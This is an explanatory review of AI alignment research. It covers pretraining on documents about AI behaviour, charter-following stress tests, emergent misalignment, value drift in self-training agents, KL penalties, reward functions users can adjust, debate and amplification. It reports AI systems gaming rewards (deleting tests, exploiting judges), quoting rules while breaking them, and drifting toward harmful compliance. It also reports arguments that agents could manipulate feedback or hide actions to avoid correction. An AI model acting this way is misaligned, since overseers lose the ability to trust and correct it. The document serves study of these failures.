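If models learn how an AI behaves from text about AI, changing that text should change their behaviour. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens of text. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. In one model's documents the AI systems behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved well.

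The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' stated goals or to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, but not those in the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action before any further training.

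| Pretraining text | Scenarios covered by the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues point out that many of the good documents describe an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, whereas the filtered text contained hardly anything about such choices.

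All four models then went through the same later training, in which they imitated good answers and learned from pairs of better and worse ones. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good documents chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The gap between them fell from 36 percentage points before this later training to 25 after it. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI ended up better than the one trained on ordinary text, possibly because clear examples of bad behaviour made that behaviour easier to discourage in later training.

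Adding the good documents only in the last 1% of pretraining worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. Without the special prompt, the model trained on them only at the end chose the harmful action 15.2% of the time after later training, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on them throughout. The documents lowered average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 points.

Language models wrote all of these nearly 15 million documents, starting from scenarios based on human writing about AI safety. Human judgement about how an AI should behave can therefore reach a model through synthetic text. But choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well in a long task. The later training also included no RL on checkable tasks, the kind of training most likely to reward something other than good conduct.

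### Reciting a rule and following it

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when later training conflicts with the documents. Their models choose which of five ships to send on a trading run. A model can follow a charter of seven rules or choose the cheapest crew, and following the charter costs about 1.5 times as much on average.

The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the price favoured the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. In a second run, they replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the dispatcher broke the charter to save money. The model then followed the charter only 13%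 of the time.

In conversation, both versions could state the charter's rules, and their answers were about equally likely to express a preference for following rules over making a profit. A developer who only asked the second version about its values would have missed the change.

RL weakened the charter's influence even without conflicting examples. In a test with a smaller model, reading the documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when the model then learned by imitation, but by only 8 when it learned by RL without written reasoning. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and used it to narrow the options, but still chose the cheapest crew, possibly because comparing prices is easier than applying seven rules and so earned reward more reliably.

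The documents also had a limited effect on rules that the later training examples did not cover. When the examples covered five of the seven rules, GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a version not trained on documents about the charter.

These results are compatible with those of Tice and colleagues, whose later training mostly concerned other risks and so did little to counter what the models had learned in pretraining. Baines and colleagues, by contrast, trained directly against the charter, which was fictional, so nothing else in pretraining supported it. Honesty and kindness appear throughout human writing and may be harder to displace, but this experiment did not test that.

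### How a narrow reward can change a character

Training can also change values that seem unrelated to it. In a 2025 experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests. The model then said in unrelated conversations that it wanted to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Marks and colleagues explain it by treating each training example as evidence about the assistant's character:

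new odds = old odds × (chance that character A would write this / chance that character B would)

Suppose a model initially assigns a 99% probability to the assistant being conscientious and 1% to it being malicious. A conscientious programmer leaves a serious security hole in 1% of programs, and a malicious one in 50%. One insecure program raises the probability of malice to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. A malicious character would do many other harmful things, so the change spreads well beyond code.

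Now suppose the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a class on security. Both characters would write it about equally often, so the odds barely change. Inoculation prompting uses this idea by rewording the training prompt to request the unwanted behaviour. When researchers did this with the same insecure programs, the model no longer became broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach the child to be a bully.

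The arithmetic is a simplification, and Marks and colleagues think the evidence doesn't support a strict version of it. But studies of models' internal activity give the idea some support. In GPT-4o, researchers found a pattern of activity that grew stronger as the model became misaligned, and that also appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening the pattern increased the misbehaviour, and suppressing the pattern reduced it.

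In a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, published by Anthropic in November 2025, the narrow behaviour of reward hacking spread into wider misbehaviour, and a change in wording reduced the spread. Tice and colleagues cite the study as evidence that emergent misalignment can arise in realistic training. They found that adding good documents to pretraining did not prevent emergent misalignment, so such documents may not be a substitute for the wording change.

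Conversation may again fail to reveal the problem. Baines and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Qi and colleagues with Hacker-Opus, a model trained to seek reward. It took destructive actions to get reward, but in chat tests it looked the same as the comparison model.

### Values in systems that train themselves

Self-training leaves developers with less control over what a model learns from. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested several self-improving systems before and after self-training. Among them were four Absolute Zero models, which set their own coding tasks. All became more likely to comply with harmful requests. They also repeated the training with two models for 200 steps, tested them every ten steps, and found that safety declined gradually.

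Absolute Zero's reliable check on answers therefore did not keep the models cautious. Their caution could weaken even if the tasks contained nothing harmful. The reward depended on code and would not have counteracted a growing tendency to comply with any request.

Zhao and colleagues found that the version of Absolute Zero based on Llama-3.1-8B wrote, in one piece of reasoning, that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They called this an "uh-oh moment" and recommended more research on safety. They reported that such reasoning appeared only occasionally, and did not measure how often the original Llama model produced it. The sentence may, like Claude's paperclips, come from fiction about AI, and it is weak evidence that self-play gave the model a lasting aim.

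An agent's behaviour can also change while its weights stay fixed. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent solve software problems and save lessons from them. When the agent could see these lessons, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. In another test, a customer-service agent behaved well for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60, it was giving refunds too freely. In a third system, software repeatedly rearranged the steps an agent used for coding, and refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. In the final arrangement, the agent wrote three answers and chose the most promising, which was often the most detailed and therefore the most dangerous.

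*SEABench* (2026) objects that before-and-after comparisons like these do not show that self-improvement caused the failures. The steady decline in the 200-step runs is less likely to be due to chance, but further training on human-written coding problems might have had the same effect. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) provides some independent support. It found that safety declined over as many as 800 steps even when agents learned from harmless experience. The decline was especially marked when that experience emphasised carrying out tasks, which leaves few examples of refusal in an agent's memory.

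### Must an isolated system lose its values?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, make a much stronger claim. They argue that a group of AI agents cannot keep improving, stay isolated from people and remain safe all at once. Their argument depends on four assumptions:

- **Standard:** safety means closeness to a fixed distribution, π*, which gives the probability that each possible text should have by human standards.
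- **Isolation:** the agents' next state, Θ_{t+1}, depends on their current state, Θ_t, and on chance, but receives no new information about π*.
- **Training:** in each round, the agents learn to imitate a finite sample of their own output, and nothing else.
- **Forgetting:** if a kind of text and everything similar to it are missing from the sample, the agents become less likely to produce it.

The first step uses a standard result in information theory, the data processing inequality:

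I(π*; Θ_{t+1}) ≤ I(π*; Θ_t)

I is mutual information, which measures how much the agents' state reveals about the human standard. It cannot increase without outside input. Rare items are lost in model collapse, and the second step applies this pattern to safe responses. Wang and colleagues conclude that the distance from π* grows as the agents stop producing the rarer safe responses.

The two sides of the inequality can be equal, so information need not be lost. A system that copied itself perfectly would lose nothing. The inequality also concerns what the agents know about human values, not how they act. Agents could keep all of this knowledge and still act against those values, as the trading model did when it quoted the charter and chose the cheapest crew.

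The second step holds only if safe responses have already become rare, and the measure of distance has a further problem. Wang and colleagues use the KL divergence of the agents' output from the human standard, which also counts loss of variety as loss of safety. Suppose two replies to a request are equally good and a third is dangerous:

| | Good reply A | Good reply B | Dangerous reply | Divergence |
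|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human standard | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 |
| Model 1 | 99% | 1% | 0% | 1.61 |
| Model 2 | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.11 |

By this measure, a model that gives the dangerous reply a tenth of the time is much safer than one that never gives it.

The assumption about training excludes many real systems. Without any new information from people, a group of agents could still keep its original data, which greatly limits model collapse, or use a frozen copy of its first model to reject bad output. Self-play can also aim at safety, as in *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), where a model learns to defend itself against attacks that worked on it before. The argument does show that an isolated system cannot correct values that were wrong from the start or learn about later changes in what people want, but not that it must lose the values it has.

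Wang and colleagues also ran two self-improving systems based on Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds. In the one that used RL, the average harmfulness of responses to adversarial prompts rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale, and truthfulness fell. The other system, which stored summaries of conversations, lost truthfulness faster but became vulnerable to such prompts more slowly. These declines are worrying, but the theorem assumes that a system learns only by imitating its own output, and neither of these did. Both systems were isolated, so the experiment could not show whether contact with people would have prevented the decline.

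The paper's other evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Agents there founded a religion called Crustafarianism and encouraged one another's posts about destroying human civilisation. Wang and colleagues treat the site as a closed system. However, *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis which found that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, a sign that people often prompted the posts. The posts also do not show whether the models behind them had changed.

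### When values survive further training

RL does not always make a model less safe. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters after RL on mathematics or programming problems with checkable answers. On five sets of harmful or sensitive prompts, the models were as safe as before the training or safer.

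Cho and colleagues also proved that the average safety of a model's answers stays the same if safe and unsafe ways of answering are equally likely to earn reward. The middle row of the phone-sales example shows this case, since misleading customers neither helps nor hurts sales. This condition is plausible for school mathematics, where a correct solution rarely requires doing anything harmful. It is much less plausible for sales, negotiation or any task where the model can cheat on the test.

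For cases where the condition fails, they proved a limit on how much safety can change, but the limit can be too loose to help. In the phone-sales example, when misleading customers succeeds 70% of the time, the share of honest conversations falls from 90% to 55%. The formula allows a change of up to 117 percentage points, although no share can change by more than 100.

It is unclear why these models stayed safe while the Absolute Zero models did not. Cho and colleagues trained their own models on human-written problems and stopped early, whereas the Absolute Zero models generated their own tasks. The two studies also used different safety tests. Both mainly measured responses to harmful requests, which is only a small part of what people mean by values.

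*Value Drifts* (2025) measured values more directly by tracking the positions models took during training. Models acquired most of their values by imitating example answers. Later training on common sets of preferred and rejected answers changed those values very little, because both kinds of answer tended to express similar values. When the researchers built a set in which the values differed sharply, the same kind of training could override the values learned earlier. This fits the sales example, since training changes a value only when reward depends on it. It is hard to find comparable measurements from before and after the large-scale RL that leading developers now use.

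Staying close to human data is not always good for a model's values. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, a model trained on text that included ordinary human writing about AI was more likely to choose harmful actions than one trained on text with most of that writing removed. Brach and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 232,000 machine-written posts from Moltbook, and its score on a truthfulness test fell from 36.6% to 18.7%. Training on the same amount of human-written text from Reddit lowered the score almost as much, to 21.4%.

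## Ways to keep values anchored when human data is scarce

A value anchor is anything that keeps a model's aims close to human ones as training continues. People can demonstrate or rate only a tiny share of what a self-training model does, so researchers have looked for ways to use that limited human judgement to constrain the rest of its training.

### A KL penalty towards human-like behaviour

The KL penalty that kept Diplomacy agents close to human play can also safeguard a model's values. Developers use the same penalised objective whether the reward comes from human preferences or checkable answers, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out.

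Suppose a model trained to imitate people would delete the tests it has to pass once in a million opportunities. Deleting them earns 1 extra unit of reward, and the penalty weight λ is 0.05. A policy that always deletes them has a KL divergence from the imitator of log(1,000,000), or about 13.8, so its penalty is:

0.05 × 13.8 = 0.69

This is less than the extra reward, so always deleting the tests scores higher than never deleting them. Under the best policy, the odds of deleting them are 0.000001 × exp(1/0.05), or about 485 to 1, so the trained model deletes the tests 99.8% of the time.

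Lowering the imitator's probability of deleting the tests helps little, because the penalty depends on the logarithm of that probability. If the imitator deleted the tests once in a billion opportunities, the best policy would still delete them about a third of the time. Doubling λ would cut the original figure from 99.8% to 2%, but it would also double the penalty on every useful departure from human behaviour. The penalty rules out an action only if the imitator gives it a probability of exactly zero, which language models almost never do.

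Developers can also weaken the penalty by updating the policy it compares the model to, as in Nvidia's ProRL. The penalty then limits how far the model moves between these updates, but not how far it moves in total.

### Why a good imitator can be a weak restraint

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that developers who want an agent to stay close to people can only penalise its distance from a model of people. Suppose people never take a certain action, while the model and the agent both take it once in a thousand opportunities. The agent's divergence from people is then infinite, but the penalty is zero because the agent matches the model.

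Their theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the record of human behaviour. It gives a program of n bits a starting weight of 2^(−n), then lowers the weight of programs that predict badly. The argument has four steps:

1. For any program that predicts people well, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some event E happens, and then does whatever earns the most reward.
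2. If E has never happened, both programs have made the same predictions, so the data cannot tell them apart.
3. If the longer program needs Δ extra bits, it keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the shorter one.
4. Once E happens, an agent can seek reward for the rest of its life at a total cost of about Δ bits of KL divergence.

If Δ were 20, the imitator would assign reward-seeking a probability of about one in a million, as in the deleted-tests example. A real program would need many more bits to describe the event, the reward and a search for good actions. But at a λ of 0.05, even 1,000 bits would subtract only about 35 units of reward, which an agent gaining one extra unit a day would recover in five weeks.

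More human data barely helps, because its only effect is to raise the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

No computer can run the ideal imitator, and language models may approximate it poorly. The theorem shows only that a high-reward policy exists within the penalty, and training might not find it. The result is alarming only if near-maximal reward is dangerous, for example because the agent can get it by seizing control of the reward.

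The researchers tested part of the argument by having Mixtral, an open language model, play a teacher in a chat. The teacher earned reward when a classifier rated the student's replies as positive, and its total divergence from the original Mixtral had a fixed limit. The teacher learned to say nothing. The student then often said nothing either, which the classifier scored as neutral, and the short turns left room for more rewards.

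The first empty replies used up much of the divergence allowance. After that, the original Mixtral also predicted silence, so further empty replies added almost no divergence. Silence was at least as common in longer chats with the same total allowance, so a low average divergence per word offers little reassurance. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's chats in 85% of comparisons under the tighter limit and 89% under the looser one. A silent teacher is harmless, and the wider argument also requires that the highest-reward policies are usually simple, which the experiment did not test.

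Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that keeps several plausible models of a person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three models give an action 30%, 20% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. With the leftover probability, a person is asked what to do. As long as the true model is among those kept, a penalty based on the imitator is at least as strict as one based on the person's real behaviour.

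Requests become rare because the sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking is finite, but their total number may still be unlimited, for example if the probability at step t falls as t^(−0.4). Nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator at a practical scale. Cohen and colleagues also accept that staying this close to people could limit how far a system surpasses them.

### Rewards that users adjust

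To let users steer what an agent learns from experience, Silver and Sutton propose a neural network that observes the agent's dealings with its user and surroundings, then outputs a reward. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might calculate:

R = w₁ × sleep + w₂ × steps − w₃ × resting heart rate

The agent would practise extensively to raise its reward, R, while occasional feedback from the user adjusted the weights of the network that sets R. Silver and Sutton expect a small amount of human data to direct a large amount of learning. If an agent making paperclips began to alarm people, the network would change the reward before the agent used up the Earth's resources.

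There is some precedent for relying on a small amount of human feedback. In 2017, researchers used about an hour of it to teach simulated agents complex new behaviours. However, those agents had no way to influence the people who rated them.

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of RL agents, objects that an agent could manipulate the signals that determine its reward. It could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to give good feedback. Adjusting the weights on these signals, even if there are 100 of them, does not help if the agent can exploit every possible setting.

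Developers usually deal with a faulty reward by watching the agent, changing the reward and training again. Byrnes expects this to work until an agent can plan well enough to foresee the correction and avoid it, perhaps by hiding what it is doing. He also argues that current chatbots are fairly decent because they learned to behave like people by predicting human text. An RL agent that sees people queuing for ice cream learns how to get ice cream, but gains no reason to respect queues. This argument is weaker for agents that start from pretraining, though more RL may erode what they learned there.

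Silver acknowledged in a DeepMind podcast that making such systems safe needs an enormous amount of research. He suggested that a system that responds to people's distress could be safer than one with a fixed goal. Silver and Sutton compare this to how people revise the goals they set one another, and say it does not guarantee perfect alignment. The approach is reasonable for mistakes that people can see and correct in time, but it does not deal with an agent that manipulates the signs of distress.

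Part of the disagreement is about what to aim for. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a 2023 event at which Sutton argued that it may be desirable, and even necessary, to give advanced AI agents autonomy one day.

Byrnes supports his argument with examples and a challenge to propose a reward function that he cannot exploit. This doesn't prove that every adjustable reward must fail, and he thinks a good one probably exists. He may have been too optimistic about existing models. In 2025 he expected developers to fix the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model very soon, yet newer agents still cheated often in BAITBENCH's 2026 tests.

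### Written principles

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes expects failures of this kind partly because programmers write RL reward functions in code, not in natural language. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles in ordinary language. The model uses them to criticise and revise its own answers, then learns to imitate the revisions. A model then compares pairs of answers using the principles, and those comparisons provide the reward for RL.

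Anthropic's early principles were short, separate instructions. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 is much longer and gives reasons for its instructions. But even a long document can describe only a few of the situations a model will encounter. For example, an instruction not to be condescending is useful only to a reader who already knows how people talk down to one another. The model therefore gets most of the necessary judgement from pretraining, and the principles indicate which parts to apply.

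A short text can work well as an anchor. Once Claude could read a description of human Hanabi conventions, its Hanabi programs scored much higher with a partner that followed them. But the score with that partner was an independent test, and there is no such test for a principle such as honesty. Developers cannot rely on a model's own account of its principles either, because the trading models recited their charter while breaking it.

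Using a model as the judge also leaves open who checks its verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on maths problems, with a smaller Gemini model judging its answers. They kept the correct answers out of training and used them only for evaluation. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. A developer training a model to be kind would have no answer key with which to detect such a decline.

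People can audit a random sample instead. To estimate a failure rate θ with a standard error of τ, they need to label about this many answers:

n = θ(1 − θ) / τ²

Estimating a 10% failure rate with a standard error of 1 percentage point takes a sample of about 900 answers, whether the model has given a million answers or a billion. Rarer failures need larger samples for the same relative precision. Estimating a 1% failure rate with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 9,900 answers.

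People can also label a smaller sample to measure an AI judge's errors, then let the judge assess the rest. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that this saves human labels only if each label reduces uncertainty more than it would in a direct audit. Both methods assume that people can recognise failures.

### Amplification

*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Paul Christiano, 2017) compares how AlphaGo Zero learns from its own search with a method for extending human judgement. For example, a person deciding whether a 500-page safety report is misleading can split the question into smaller ones, give these to copies of a model and combine the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, so the person has better assistants for harder questions.

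*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes iterated amplification, in which a person divides a hard question into parts that AI assistants help answer. Together, the person and the assistants play the role that search plays in AlphaGo Zero. People would not need to judge the hardest questions unaided, but they would need to divide them well.

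Go may be a misleading guide to whether amplification preserves values. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, observes that people often see no difference between capability and alignment in Go, because a better program is one that plays better. Amplification also lacks the final score that exposes errors in Go, so a mistake in dividing a question or imitating the combined answer could pass into the next round.

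Christiano hoped to test possible solutions within AlphaGo Zero's design. Eliezer Yudkowsky was more sceptical in MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*. He saw no concrete version of the proposal in which all the parts worked together, because each answer to one of his objections seemed to make another problem worse.

### Debate

AI safety via debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, turns judging answers into a two-player game. Two copies of a model argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model chooses the winner. The hope is that defending a lie is harder than exposing it. Since one copy's gain is the other's loss, the copies can learn by self-play.

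Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how much a judge would need to read. One debater writes out every step of a calculation, and the other points to a step that it considers wrong. The judge checks only that step. If the calculation is a circuit with s simple logical operations, the judge needs to read at most this many bits:

log₂ s + 3

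The judge's work grows very slowly with the size of the task, from about 23 bits for a million operations to 33 for a billion. The proof assumes perfect debaters and a judge who never makes a mistake about the disputed step. It also assumes that the question divides into steps with definite answers, which may not be true of a question like whether a remark was unkind.

Kenton and colleagues tested debate by adding a critic to their maths experiment. The same model played both solver and critic. If a fraction r of the judge's votes accepted the solution, the solver earned r and the critic earned 1 − r.

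| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Accuracy with the critic stayed near its peak instead of falling. The model learned to exploit a weaker judge sooner, but a round of rebuttal compensated for this.

Debate also gave the model a new way to exploit the judge. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. The researchers fixed this by capping objections at 150 words, though this also limited how clearly the critic could explain a real mistake. They think debate training will probably lead to such exploitation unless developers restrict the players.

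A critic helps only if it knows something that the judge doesn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on code and logic problems, without training them. Debate helped in three pairs, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising mistakes, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

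Results with human judges are encouraging but modest. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two claims about unfamiliar science and technology. About half the judges began with a mistaken view of the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but questioning a single AI adviser did not help. Judges who read a debate were still wrong 42.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

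Weighted voting among several people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. AI judges gained less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier study of claims about COVID-19, AI judges given human personas reached 78.5% accuracy after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people. Whether an AI can replace the human judge therefore seems to depend on the model and the questions.

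All these experiments used questions with known answers. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used subjective questions, so the judges' accuracy could not be calculated. Many questions about values are also subjective, which makes it hard to tell whether a debate has improved a judge's view or only changed it.

### Fresh human data throughout training

A simpler approach is to keep adding new human examples and ratings as the model trains. Suppose each round of practice moves a model's values a distance d from human ones, and the human data then corrects a share h of the distance that existed before the round. If x is that distance, the new distance is:

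(1 − h)x + d

If a model's values drift by d each round and people correct a fraction h of the accumulated drift, the model's distance from the intended values settles at d/h. When d is 1, correcting 10% each round keeps the distance at 10, and correcting 1% lets it reach 100. If stronger models practice more between corrections, d rises and people have to correct a larger share to keep the distance the same. Real drift is unlikely to be this regular, but the example shows why correcting a small fixed share might limit drift without preventing it.

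The available measurements mostly concern skills and language. Keeping 10% of the original text nearly prevented model collapse in one experiment, and a tenth of each AlphaProof training batch came from Mathlib's proofs. Neither figure measures how much human data would keep a model honest, and experiments that test this directly are hard to find.

The situations that examples cover may matter more than their share of the training data. In the trading experiment, changing 2% of the examples was enough to make a model stop following its charter, because those examples showed what to do when the charter and profit conflicted. A few human examples of the right choice in such conflicts might work equally well to keep a model following its charter, but the experiment did not test this.

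The data also has to be updated as the model's behaviour changes. Elasky and colleagues note that developers typically collect human labels in advance, so the labels fit the model's behaviour less well as training changes it. New abilities also create gaps in the data. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed, Irving described a DeepMind model that had learned to avoid racist remarks when answering factual questions. After the team trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions acceptably but would write racist poems.

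### How much human input each approach needs

Debate may need only a few more human judgements for a much larger task, but those judgements can become harder, because they have to remain sound as the debaters become more persuasive. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study of four oversight games in which debate did best, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

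| Approach | Human input | Effect of a more capable model |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Behaviour to imitate, and possibly answers to requests for help | Finds more unhuman actions that earn enough to pay the penalty |
| User-adjusted reward | Goals and continuing feedback | Can influence the feedback, so people have to check it more carefully |
| Written principles | The text, pretraining data and audits of the judge | May need little more text, but its failures are harder to recognise |
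| Amplification and debate | Dividing questions, or judging disputed steps | Needs few extra judgements in theory, but better ones in practice |
| Fresh human data | New examples and ratings throughout training | Needs data for new abilities and more correction if practice increases |

Developers can combine these approaches. Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, says the leading companies all plan to use some mixture of character training, models that help supervise themselves, and close monitoring. He thinks this could work, but points out that all the evidence comes from models that are still below human level in important respects. Developers can notice when an attempt to make a model more capable fails and try again, but they might not get a second attempt after a serious enough alignment failure.
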